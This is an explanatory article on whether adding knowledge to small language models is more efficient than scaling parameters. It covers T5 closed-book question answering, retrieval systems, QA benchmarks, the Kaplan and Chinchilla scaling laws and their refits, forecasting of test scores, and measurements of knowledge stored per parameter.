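# Language-model performance and parameter count, and what it costs to add knowledge instead of scaling

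## Two ways to make a language model know more

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next or missing piece of it. Chatbots and many translation and question-answering systems use language models. Developers have improved these models largely by making them bigger, which works reliably but is expensive. Other researchers keep the model small and supply facts in other ways, such as an extra training task, an attached memory, or a collection of documents that the system can search. Around 2020, several of these small models answered factual questions as well as a plain model many times their size. Some researchers concluded that adding knowledge is the more efficient way to make a model know more. Whether that follows depends largely on what one counts as a cost.

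"Know" has a thin meaning here: a model knows a fact if it produces the right answer when someone asks for it.

Text enters a model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, which multiply them by other numbers and add the results. Those other numbers are the model's parameters. They start out random, and training adjusts them. Researchers write N for the number of parameters, and they usually mean N when they refer to a model's size.

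During training the model repeatedly has to predict a token that the training program has withheld. The loss is the average penalty for the probabilities it gives to the tokens that actually belong there:

loss = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

Here n is the number of withheld tokens and each p is the probability that the model gave to the correct one. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6, and certainty in the right token gives zero. After each batch of text, the training program slightly adjusts all the parameters in the direction that would have lowered the loss. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. It grows roughly in proportion to both the number of parameters and the number of tokens processed, so a model twice as large, trained on twice as much text, needs about four times as much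 compute.

T5, a family of models that Google released in 2019, is the plain baseline in most of the comparisons that follow. Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues introduced it in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019). They treated every language task as turning one text into another, so the same model could translate, summarise or answer questions without any change to its design. They trained T5 mainly on about 750 gigabytes of filtered English web pages, removing 15% of the tokens from each passage in short runs and training the model to generate the missing text. Each model processed about a trillion tokens. The four sizes that matter here are Base (220 million parameters), Large (770 million), 3B (about 3 billion) and 11B (about 11 billion), a fiftyfold range. The three largest have the same number of layers. T5-11B is much wider than T5-Large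 because the chips that Raffel and colleagues used are most efficient at very large matrix multiplications.

Extra compute can go toward longer training as well as a larger model. Raffel and colleagues tested three ways to use four times the compute of their 220-million-parameter model: training it four times as long, doubling both its size and its training, and quadrupling only its size. All three improved on the original. The larger models generally did better than the small one trained for longer, and doubling both worked about as well as quadrupling the size. The researchers cautioned that a larger model also needs more compute each time someone uses it, whereas training a small model for longer adds compute only once.

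### Closed book and open book

*How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer, 2020) uses the question "When was Franklin D. Roosevelt born?" to illustrate how T5 can answer without looking anything up. During training, T5 is given a sentence about Roosevelt's birth in January 1882 with some of its words missing. Filling such gaps correctly lowers the loss, so training shifts the parameters towards values that connect the name with the date. Roberts and colleagues then fine-tuned the model (trained it a little further) on pairs of questions and answers. After that, T5 receives only the question and writes an answer token by token, taking the most probable token at each step.

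A model that answers questions without looking anything up has been compared to a student taking a closed-book exam, who has to memorise the material beforehand. The fine-tuning itself probably adds few facts. Accuracy on held-out questions typically levelled off after a few hundred steps, which suggests that the model was learning the format of the task rather than thousands of new dates.

In the open-book version, the system can consult texts when the question arrives. Lee, Chang and Toutanova (2019) built an early system of this type in *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering*. They cut the English Wikipedia into more than 13 million blocks and used one model to convert each block into a vector of 128 numbers. The stored vectors form a retrieval index. For the Roosevelt question, a second model turns the question into a vector of the same length, and the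 system finds the five blocks whose vectors match it best. A third model, the reader, scores every short stretch of text in those blocks as a possible answer. If one of the blocks opens a biography of Roosevelt, the reader can copy the date from it. The parameters don't need to link Roosevelt with 1882, but they do need to enable the system to recognise a relevant passage and find a date in it.

Whoever runs an open-book system can correct a fact by editing the text collection, and can see which passage an answer came from. Roberts and colleagues conceded that their closed-book model allows neither. Its knowledge is spread across its parameters in a form nobody can read, and training doesn't guarantee that it learns any particular fact. When it lacks a fact, it tends to produce a plausible-looking answer anyway. However, the closed-book model doesn't need an index, a search step or a long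 passage to process.

Both kinds of system are usually scored by exact match, the percentage of questions on which the answer is identical to a reference answer after both are put in lower case and stripped of punctuation, articles and extra spaces. If the reference answer is "January 30, 1882", then "january 30 1882" is correct, but "30 January 1882" and "1882" are wrong unless they are also listed as reference answers.

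Exact match probably understates closed-book models somewhat when they are compared with open-book ones. Roberts and colleagues read 150 Natural Questions answers from T5 that the program had marked wrong, and agreed with the marking on only 62% of them. In 20 cases the answer was right but worded differently, as when T5 gave an actress's full name and the key had the short one. In another 20, T5 gave a correct answer that the key had left out. A further 17 questions had no definite answer unless one knew when the question was asked or which article it was about. Strict matching affects an open-book system less if it copies its answers from Wikipedia, since the key often comes from the same wording.

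### The three sets of questions

Three collections of questions supply nearly all the evidence on T5 and its smaller rivals.

| Test set | Source of the questions | Source of the answers | Test questions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Google searches | Annotators reading a Wikipedia page | 3,610 | What does the zip in zip code stand for? (Zone Improvement Plan) |
| WebQuestions | Google's search suggestions | Crowd workers reading a database page | 2,032 | What airport is closer to downtown Houston? (William P. Hobby Airport) |
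| TriviaQA | Quiz websites | The quiz writers | 11,313 | Who wrote the novel The Eagle Has Landed? (Jack Higgins) |

The counts are those of the open versions that Lee and colleagues prepared, in which a system gets the question and no accompanying document.

Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues built *Natural Questions* from real queries of eight words or more that several people had typed into Google. They kept a query only if a Wikipedia page appeared among the top five results, and an annotator then marked the answer on that page, if it was there. Lee and colleagues made the open version by keeping only questions with an answer of at most five tokens, which left about 88,000 of the 307,373 training questions. Every remaining question therefore has a short answer that someone found in Wikipedia. This favors systems that search Wikipedia, but less than it might seem, because the web pages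 T5 was trained on probably include many of the same articles. When Roberts and colleagues gave T5 extra training on Wikipedia with its usual gap-filling task, its scores hardly changed.

WebQuestions is older, smaller and rougher. In *Semantic Parsing on Freebase from Question-Answer Pairs*, Berant, Chou and colleagues (2013) started with the question "Where was Barack Obama born?", removed parts of it, and used Google's suggestion service to fill the gaps. They repeated this with the resulting questions until they had a million. Crowd workers answered a random 100,000 of them, using only the relevant page of Freebase, a large public database of facts. The final set has 5,810 questions. Since workers could pick only from what was on the page, some reference answers are imperfect. For example, the answer key says James Madison is most famous for being "President of the United States", so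 a model that credits him with the Bill of Rights is marked wrong.

For *TriviaQA*, Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) collected 95,956 questions with their answers from 14 trivia and quiz-league sites. Quiz writers know the answer before they write the question, and they tend to include many clues. Lee and colleagues found that ordinary keyword search does well on such questions, but that a trained search component did much better than keyword search on Natural Questions and WebQuestions, where the person asking did not know the answer. Joshi and colleagues also marked answers more generously. If the answer is the subject of a Wikipedia article, they accept any alternative name that Wikipedia lists for it. Later TriviaQA scores are not all comparable, because most researchers report results on the public development questions while some use an official test set whose answers are private.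 The same T5 model scores noticeably higher on the official set.

All three collections test short, isolated facts. A model could do well on them and still reason poorly, and a method that raises these scores might not help with anything else.

### The argument for adding knowledge

To get a better score on these questions, developers can train a larger model or build a knowledge-enhanced model, a language model that receives factual knowledge through a special training task, an added memory or a searchable text collection. A special training task might hide Roosevelt's name or date of birth far more often than chance would. An added memory might hold a vector for Roosevelt, which the model uses whenever his name comes up. A searchable collection works as in the open-book case above. Developers can also combine the two approaches, as Roberts and colleagues did when they gave T5-11B extra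 training on hidden names and dates.

Zhen, Shang and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Knowledge-Enhanced Pre-trained Language Models*, made the case that adding knowledge is the better bargain. They rested it on a table that sets the four T5 models beside three knowledge-enhanced ones. Written out as premises, their argument runs:

1. A language model's performance rises with its parameter count.
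2. The rise is small for the number of parameters it takes.
3. Knowledge-enhanced models reach the same scores with far fewer parameters.
4. Of two models with the same score, the one with fewer parameters is the more efficient.
5. Therefore adding knowledge is a more efficient route to performance than adding parameters.

The following sections test each premise. The first three premises are claims about measurements, so experiments can settle them, at least for particular models and tests. Premise 4 instead defines "efficient", and the conclusion depends heavily on it.

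Premise 2 is also harder to assess than it looks. Zhen and colleagues wrote that the improvement is far less than the increase in parameters. But exact-match scores cannot exceed 100%, so a model that already answers more than 2% of questions correctly cannot improve fiftyfold to match a fiftyfold increase in size. Whether a gain is small has to be judged against something else, such as the resources another method would need to achieve it. Scaling laws, the fitted formulas that predict a model's loss from its size, data or compute, describe the diminishing returns more exactly.

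In addition to parameter count, Zhen and colleagues proposed computing resources as a measure of efficiency, which they estimated by multiplying the number of graphics processors by the hours of training. They applied this measure to three knowledge-enhanced models, but to none of those in the comparison with T5. Later in the survey, they acknowledged that added knowledge can make a model slower to use and take up a lot of storage. Their example was a system that relies on tens of millions of documents, none of which add to its parameter count.

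Another problem with the sourcing is that Zhen and colleagues cited Roberts and colleagues for the claim that adding parameters is "far less effective than directly integrating knowledge", but Roberts and colleagues presented their results as evidence that a large closed-book model can compete with open-book systems. They did say that an 11-billion-parameter model can be prohibitively expensive where resources are short, and they called for more efficient models. But they also came close to the opposite view on efficiency. Most open-book systems have to run a computationally intensive search over a whole text collection and then process a long document for each question, and they noted that a model that answers from its parameters saves the computation and memory that both steps require.

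## What scaling laws say about parameter count

Scaling laws are the main evidence for the first two premises, that performance rises with parameter count and that the rise is small relative to the number of parameters added. To derive a scaling law, researchers train many models of different sizes, record the final loss of each, and fit a curve to the results. They can then extend the curve to estimate a larger model's loss before training it.

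### Loss and parameter count

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters to predict the next token of a text. Their training text was WebText2, about 23 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The losses lay close to a simple curve:

L(N) = (Nc / N)^0.076, with Nc = 8.8 × 10¹³

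This is a power law, so multiplying N by a given factor always multiplies the loss by the same factor. The exponent, 0.076, determines how fast the loss falls. Nc only sets the height of the curve, and its value depends on how the text is divided into tokens.

For a model with 100 million parameters, Nc/N is 880,000, and raising that to the power 0.076 gives a loss of 2.83. The loss is 2.38 for a billion parameters and would be 1.99 for 10 billion, which is more than Kaplan and colleagues trained. Each tenfold increase in parameters lowers the loss by 16%. The probability the model typically gives the correct next token rises from 5.9% to 9.3%, and then to 13.6%. Doubling the parameters lowers the loss by only 5%, and halving the loss would take about 9,000 times as many parameters. A fiftyfold increase, like that across the T5 models, would lower the loss by 26%, although T5's constants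 would differ because it has a different design and training task.

The formula applies only when the number of parameters is the limiting factor. Kaplan and colleagues gave each model enough text and trained it nearly to convergence, the point at which more training hardly helps. If N grows while the amount of text stays the same, the loss eventually stops falling. They estimated that a model eight times larger needs about five times as much text to avoid a penalty, and that their own collection was large enough for models of up to about a billion parameters.

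N here excludes the embedding table, which holds a vector for every token in the vocabulary. A model with 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers has about 85 million parameters by this count, and the table for a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens adds another 39 million. Kaplan and colleagues left the table out because the losses of models with different numbers of layers then fell on a single line. With the table excluded, the model's shape had little effect on loss. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

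The curve cannot continue forever, because it approaches a loss of zero as N grows, which would mean predicting every word of every text with certainty. Kaplan and colleagues saw no flattening in their data, but they expected the formula to fail by about a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, give or take a factor of ten. They also said they had no solid theory of why the curve has this shape, which makes it hard to know when to trust it.

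### Adding the training data

By early 2022 most of the largest language models had between 175 billion and 530 billion parameters, and nearly all of them had trained on about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, asked whether this was a good use of compute. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and fitted a formula that includes the number of training tokens, D:

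L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even an ideal model would have. For example, after "She was born in", a writer might continue with a year, a city or a hospital, and no model can be certain which. The second term, A/N^α, is the extra loss from having only N parameters, however well the model is trained. The third, B/D^β, is the extra loss from stopping training after D tokens. Here N includes the embeddings.

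The published constants were slightly wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the training runs from the position and colour of the dots in one of Hoffmann and colleagues' charts, and refitted the formula. The original team confirmed that their fitting program had stopped too early. Rounding had made the published exponents even less accurate.

| Fit | E | A | α | B | β |
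|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 |

The estimates of B differ greatly between the two rows, but the second has a standard error of 1,293 because a small change in β can offset a large change in B. The other constants are estimated more precisely, with standard errors of 0.03 for E and 0.02 for each exponent.

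To compare models at the same compute, one also needs the cost of training. Each parameter takes part in about two arithmetic operations per token when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the training program works out how to adjust it. Training compute is therefore roughly C = 6ND. The formula then gives these losses:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (operations) | Loss, original constants | Loss, re-fitted constants |
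|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.53 | 2.53 |
| 1 billion | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 2.30 | 2.33 |
| 3.2 billion | 63 billion | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 2.28 | 2.29 |
| 10 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 2.34 | 2.33 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | 2.11 | 2.13 |

With the re-fitted constants, the predicted loss after training on 200 billion tokens is 2.13 for a model with 10 billion parameters and 2.33 for one with 1 billion. But the larger model takes ten times as much compute to train. With only the smaller model's compute, it can process just 20 billion tokens and loses its advantage. A model with about 3 billion parameters does better than either one at that level of compute.

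The table also shows that "small" in premise 2 depends on what is measured. Going from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters at 200 billion tokens lowers the total loss by 8%, but most of that total is E, which no model can remove. The part that more parameters can remove, A/N^α, falls by 55%, from 0.36 to 0.16. Returns still diminish, since each halving of this term takes about seven times as many parameters, and the next tenfold increase would lower the loss by only 0.09.

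Hoffmann and colleagues tested the point about compute at full scale. Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, had been trained on 300 billion tokens. They used the same compute to train Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla did better on nearly every test. In closed-book tests with 64 example questions in the prompt, it answered 35.5% of Natural Questions correctly, against 28.2% for Gopher, and 64.6% of TriviaQA, against 57.2%. Some of this gain may come from more training on Wikipedia. Chinchilla went through Wikipedia about 3.4 times, while the stated mix of texts for Gopher implies only about one and a half times.

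So premise 1, that performance rises with parameter count, is true only if the training data stays the same or grows as well. The T5 models meet this condition because all four sizes trained on the same amount of text. Because the amount of text was the same, T5-11B used about fifty times as much training compute as T5-Base, so its higher scores reflect more compute as well as more parameters.

### Why the two groups split compute differently

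Kaplan and colleagues had concluded that the best parameter count N grows with compute C as C^0.73. By their estimate, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model more than five times larger but less than double the training text. Hoffmann and colleagues instead recommended increasing both about equally, by a factor of a little over three each.

Their recommendation follows from the formula. Once C is fixed, choosing N also determines D, because D = C/(6N). Substituting this into the formula and looking for the value of N with the lowest loss gives the condition

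αA/N^α = βB/D^β

At the best split, 1% more parameters and 1% more tokens would lower the loss by the same amount. Solving for N gives growth proportional to C^(β/(α+β)). With the re-fitted constants, this exponent is 0.51 and the best ratio is around 20 tokens per parameter, which is what Chinchilla used. The original constants give a ratio of about 70. Hoffmann and colleagues also used two methods that don't depend on the formula, and both gave results consistent with the lower figure.

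Hoffmann and colleagues attributed their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues mainly to the learning rate, which controls how much each training step adjusts the model. The learning rate normally shrinks towards the end of training, which lowers the loss noticeably. Kaplan and colleagues had planned every run for about 130 billion tokens, so a loss they measured earlier in a run was higher than it would have been if the run had been planned to end there. That made training on less text look worse than it was.

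Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, found a simpler explanation for much of the gap. Embeddings make up a large share of a small model's parameters, about half when the other parameters number 10 million. That share shrinks as models grow, so the count without embeddings rises faster than the total. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embeddings, and many of their models were small enough for this to matter. Pearce and Song simulated the Chinchilla results with Kaplan's way of counting and range of sizes, and obtained exponents of 0.74 to 0.78. They also trained five tiny models and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all the parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. Changing the learning-rate schedule made much less difference.

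*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) likewise reproduces Kaplan's result by copying the batch size, the learning-rate schedule and a parameter count that omits the model's last layer. The evidence now favours the roughly equal split. This matters for judging efficiency by N, because the choice of which parameters to count was enough to change the advice on how large a model should be.

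The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is best only for minimising loss on a fixed training budget. Smaller models are cheaper to run, so a developer who expects heavy use has reason to train a smaller model on more than 20 tokens per parameter.

### What "predictable" means

When researchers call the loss predictable, they mean that a smooth curve fits the results of one family of models, trained by one recipe on one body of text. The curve is very accurate within the range of model sizes used to fit it, and less accurate outside that range. The MIT researcher Jacob Andreas similarly said in MIT EECS's *How to build AI scaling laws for efficient LLM training* that past laws had always covered a single model or family, one dataset and one developer.

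Researchers now use the formulas of 2020 and 2022 mostly as starting points. According to *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026), the leading AI companies forecast their largest training runs almost entirely with curves that relate loss to compute alone, keeping the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed. Such a curve can predict the loss of the next model in a series, but it doesn't separate the effect of parameter count from that of the number of training tokens. Researchers who need to separate the two still often start from Hoffmann's formula and correct it. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026), for example, adds a term for overfitting, which matters when a developer runs short of new text.

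Videau and colleagues tested how accurately Hoffmann's formula predicts loss. They fitted it to 302 training runs and used it to predict others. The average error was 0.8% of the loss for runs within the range of the fitted runs, 1.5% for larger models, and 2.5% for runs beyond the range in both model size and data. In a second set of runs that they trained themselves, the error reached 5.2% for the runs furthest outside the range. At a loss of 2.3, a 5.2% error is 0.12, more than half the improvement from ten times the parameters in the example above.

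The errors are largest where N and D are most out of balance, and Videau and colleagues trace them to the plus sign between the two terms. Because the formula simply adds them, the advantage of a 10-billion-parameter model over a 1-billion-parameter one is 0.20 at any amount of data. In the actual runs, raising N and D together helped more than the sum of the two separate gains, so extra parameters are worth more to a model that has plenty of data. Videau and colleagues therefore raise the sum to a power k before adding E:

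L(N, D) = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

When k = 1, this is Hoffmann's formula. Fitting k to the data reduced the 5.2% error to 0.7%, but in the other set of runs it reduced the error at the most distant point only from 2.5% to 2.3%.

A good fit doesn't guarantee a good forecast either. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs, fitted Hoffmann's formula to each in the usual way, and searched for other constants that matched the data at least as well. They then extended the curves to 300 times the largest compute in each set. The compute needed to reach a given loss differed between curves for the same set by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set. Part of the spread came from the usual fitting method, which often stopped short of the best fit. But in an artificial example, two curves that were both within 1% of the best possible fit still differed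 by a factor of 75.

Long forecasts of loss can still succeed, but their accuracy depends on the formula. Delphi is a set of 88 training runs by the Marin community, all made with the same recipe. *Meta Models* (2026) describes a test that used the smaller runs to predict the loss of seven larger ones, the largest of which used 333 times as much compute as any of the smaller runs. Hoffmann's formula missed by 0.149 on average, while the Delphi team's own earlier forecast missed by only 0.018.

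Changing a model's design can also change the exponent. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) compares a standard design with one that gains parameters during training. At 10²⁰ operations, which is within the measured range, the standard design needs 1.6 times as much compute to reach the same loss. Extrapolating the fitted curves to 10²⁵ operations gives 2.7 times, and a run with eight times the compute of the fitted runs did match the curve's prediction. A law fitted to plain models therefore gives no direct estimate for a model with an entity memory or a search component.

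### From loss to test scores

The argument for adding knowledge relies on test scores, which are harder to predict than loss. This is partly because loss is averaged over all tokens, most of which have nothing to do with any particular fact, and partly because a question is usually marked simply right or wrong. For example, a model might give 1882, the correct year of Franklin Roosevelt's birth, a probability of 10% and 1884 a probability of 40%. A larger model might give them 35% and 38%. Its loss on that token would be less than half the smaller model's, but it would still answer 1884 and be marked wrong. A slight further shift in the probabilities would make its answer right.

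Conversely, a tiny change in average loss can accompany a large change in scores. Chinchilla's loss should be only about 0.03 lower than Gopher's according to the re-fitted formula, but Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, while Gopher scored 60.0%.

Researchers who forecast scores usually fit an S-shaped curve, which starts at the score for guessing, rises, and levels off near the top. *Universal scaling law* (2026) uses a closely related form, a power law for the quantity

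ln((accuracy − a) / (1 − accuracy))

where a is the lowest score one would expect, such as 25% on a test with four options per question. Some researchers go from compute to accuracy directly. Others take two steps, first predicting the loss on the correct answers and then converting that into accuracy.

In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple (2025) found that forecasting accuracy directly worked better than the two-step method, in which errors compound. In models with up to 17 billion parameters, a simple power law described the logarithm of accuracy on several popular tests, provided that the ratio of tokens to parameters stayed fixed. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) also reports trouble with the two-step method, which it applies to the Delphi models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, using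 stronger models from other sources to help fit the second step. The S-shaped curve fitted well. But when many of the larger models were held back for testing, the first step, which predicts the probability of the written solution from compute, was inaccurate, and so was the forecast of accuracy.

Multiple-choice tests are the easier case, since the model only has to rank a few given answers. T5 has to write its answer, as do the models in Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*. They gave 128 problems from GSM8K and 128 from a harder set of competition problems to Pythia, a family of eight models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They let the models attempt each problem many times and measured how often at least one of k attempts succeeded. The formula has a familiar shape:

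−ln(success rate) = E₀ + C₀/C^a

Schaeffer and colleagues needed data from models with at least about a hundredth of the largest training run's compute to forecast that run's performance reliably. Using parameter count (N) and the amount of training data (D) instead of compute alone fitted the existing results better but hardly improved the forecast. They also tried predicting success from the probability that a model assigned to a written reference solution. The constants in that formula were much more stable, settling even when the data came only from models with about a hundred-thousandth of the largest run's compute, but the forecasts were about as accurate as the others.

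The fitted constants are specific to the Pythia family and its training text, and don't hold for language models in general. For a single attempt at a GSM8K problem, E₀ was about 2, which would limit the success rate to about 14% however much compute went into training. Newer models trained on other data do far better.

Researchers disagree about how many tests follow a smooth curve. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported predictable scaling. Scores improved smoothly as the loss fell on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, scores got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, were too noisy, or showed no trend. Small choices in set-up also mattered. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, one research group's models improved steadily while another's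 went up and down. The two groups' set-ups differed in the number of answer options, among other things.

The 39% is probably not a general rate. Lourie and colleagues used data from only two projects and noted that one apparent lack of trend arose because the models covered too narrow a range of loss. Their result is also compatible with Apple's, since Krajewski and colleagues kept the training recipe and the token-to-parameter ratio fixed and used popular tests. A more flexible method may help with the irregular cases. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network to forecast scores from the losses on individual tokens, and it beats S-shaped curves based on average loss by 44% over 66 tasks.

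*Capability Salience Vector* (2025) shows that models with the same training compute can score differently on a test if they learned from different text. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) summarises a 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that loss remains a good guide to ability across changes in size, design and even tokenisation, as long as the training data stays the same. Comparisons between T5 and knowledge-enhanced models don't meet that condition, because many knowledge-enhanced models got their knowledge from extra or different text. These models have to be tested directly, because a plain model's loss is a poor substitute for their scores.

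One recent study, *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026), directly measured how parameter count affects performance on factual questions. Singh, Yu and colleagues trained models with 30 million to 3 billion parameters and fitted Hoffmann's formula separately to nine tests, then added a term for retrieval. They predicted perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the model finds the correct answer, because it changes more smoothly than accuracy.

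| Test | Average error, random held-out runs | Average error, model size left out of the fit |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing the likeliest continuation) | 2.2% | 4.9% |
| Natural Questions | 7.2% | 17.4% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 11.5% | 21.1% |
| SciQ (science questions) | 13.1% | 24.0% |

The errors are several times larger than those for ordinary loss, and they roughly double when the formula is applied to a model size it wasn't fitted to. The fitted exponent for N also varies by test, from 0.16 on CommonsenseQA to 0.53 on SciQ, with an implausible 2.0 on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require multi-step reasoning. On Natural Questions the exponent is 0.36, close to the one for ordinary loss. But the formula still predicts how probable the right answer is, so a forecast of exact match would also include the error from converting that probability into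 right and wrong answers.

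## How factual recall grows with model size

In 2020, Roberts and colleagues tested four sizes of T5 on Natural Questions, WebQuestions and TriviaQA to measure how many factual questions each answered correctly. Later claims about the efficiency of knowledge-enhanced models use those scores as a baseline.

### T5 at four sizes

Roberts and colleagues fine-tuned each model separately for each set of questions. They trained it for 20,000 steps on 90% of the training questions and used the other 10% to choose the best version. They used the same settings as the original T5 work for every model size.

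| Model | Parameters | Natural Questions | WebQuestions | TriviaQA (public development set) | TriviaQA (official test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Base | 220 million | 25.9 | 27.9 | 23.8 | 29.1 |
| T5-Large | 770 million | 28.5 | 30.6 | 28.7 | 35.9 |
| T5-3B | 3 billion | 30.4 | 33.6 | 35.1 | 43.4 |
| T5-11B | 11 billion | 32.6 | 37.2 | 42.3 | 50.1 |

The fiftyfold range in size is about 5.6 doublings, so the average gain per doubling is 1.2 points on Natural Questions, 1.6 on WebQuestions and 3.7 on the official TriviaQA test.

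On TriviaQA the gain per doubling hardly changes, at 3.8 points between Base and Large, 3.8 between Large and 3B, and 3.6 between 3B and 11B. The other two sets are less regular, but neither shows a clear levelling off. Doubling T5-Base takes another 220 million parameters, while the last doubling before 11 billion takes another 5.5 billion for about the same gain. If the trend on Natural Questions continued, a plain T5 would need more than 800 billion parameters to reach 40%. Nobody has trained such a T5, and a forecast that far beyond the data could easily be wrong.

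The supervised tasks in T5's original training don't explain the trend. They included reading comprehension, so T5 had already practised answering questions about a given passage. To check whether this mattered, Roberts and colleagues repeated the experiment with T5.1.1, a later series trained only on unlabelled text. Its scores were within 2.4 points of the original T5's at every size and rose at about the same rate.

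Strict marking is a bigger problem because it counts some right answers as wrong. No T5 model scored above 36% on Natural Questions under strict marking. Roberts and colleagues checked one T5 model's answers by hand and estimated its accuracy at 57.8% after correcting for right answers marked wrong and dropping questions that had no definite answer. The correction for T5-Base could be larger or smaller, so the true gain per doubling on Natural Questions is uncertain.

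Even a perfectly marked test doesn't measure how much a model knows. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) give the example of two of Meta's LLaMA models. On a test of world knowledge, the model with 70 billion parameters scored 63.6% and the one with 7 billion scored 48.9%, so the model ten times the size scored 1.3 times as high. The larger model could still hold more than 1.3 times as many facts, because the additional facts it has learned may be ones that the test rarely covers.

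### Measuring capacity in bits

Allen-Zhu and Li measured a model's knowledge capacity, the number of bits of factual information it can store per parameter. Choosing between two equally likely options takes one bit of information, and choosing among n such options takes log₂ n bits.

It is hard to measure how many bits of fact a real web page contains, so the study used data about invented people. Each person has a birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer, drawn at random from fixed lists, and a random pronoun. There are 67,200 possible birth dates, so a date contains 16 bits, and 300 universities, so a university contains about 8. One person's details total 47.6 bits. The names are drawn from 160 million possible ones, and with 10 million people, the information about which names appear in the data adds about 4 bits per person.

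A program turned these details into short biographies, varying the wording and order of the sentences. Allen-Zhu and Li then trained models from scratch on the biographies alone, until each fact had appeared 1,000 times. To find out what a model had learned, they added up its loss on the tokens that carry facts and ignored filler such as "received mentorship and guidance from". Expressed in bits, this loss is the uncertainty that remains. For M people and a model with N parameters:

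bits per parameter = M × [(log₂ 160,000,000 − loss on name) + (47.6 − loss on details)] / N

A model that has learned every detail has zero loss on the details, but its loss on the name cannot fall below log₂ M, because nothing in the text indicates which person comes next. Perfect recall of 10 million people requires storing about 516 million bits. Allen-Zhu and Li trained a model with about 255 million parameters (20 layers and vectors of 1,024 numbers) on this set. For perfect recall, it would need to store 2.0 bits per parameter.

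Models stored at most about two bits of knowledge per parameter. The best models reached this limit at sizes from 1 million to 500 million parameters, and none exceeded 2.3 bits. When the data contained no more than 1.8 bits per parameter, models learned nearly all of it. A model's shape made little difference, and the LLaMA and Mistral designs did about as well as GPT-2.

The models could also use these facts to answer questions. Allen-Zhu and Li fine-tuned them on questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half. The models correctly answered most questions about facts they had memorised, and accuracy dropped modestly only in models that had reached their storage limit.

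The limit of 2 bits per parameter applies only after long training. When each fact appeared 100 times instead of 1,000, capacity fell to about 1 bit. Rounding each parameter from 16 bits to 8 after training did not measurably reduce capacity, but rounding it to 4 bits reduced capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter.

### Why another method gives 3.6 bits

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, found a higher figure using data with no structure. Each training example was a string of 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carries 11 bits and each string 704. No general rule can predict such a string, so a model can do better than random guessing only by memorizing it.

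In "How much do language models memorize?", researchers trained models with about 100,000 to 20 million parameters on increasingly large sets of strings. The number of bits memorised rose with the size of the set until it reached a plateau of about 3.6 bits per parameter, which they took as the model's capacity. Storing each parameter with 32 bits of precision instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra precision did not add capacity.

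Morris and colleagues didn't investigate why their figure is higher than Allen-Zhu and Li's, but the experiments differ in ways that could explain it. Every token of a random string counts as information, whereas a model trained on biographies must also learn English sentences and connect a name with its details in many different wordings. The random strings were also repeated far more often. Morris and colleagues trained for a million steps on 2,048 strings at a time. Their model with 6.9 million parameters could hold about 36,000 strings, so each string in a set that size would have appeared more than 50,000 times. Allen-Zhu and Li doubted that training beyond 1,000 exposures would help much, so the kind of data is the likelier explanation.

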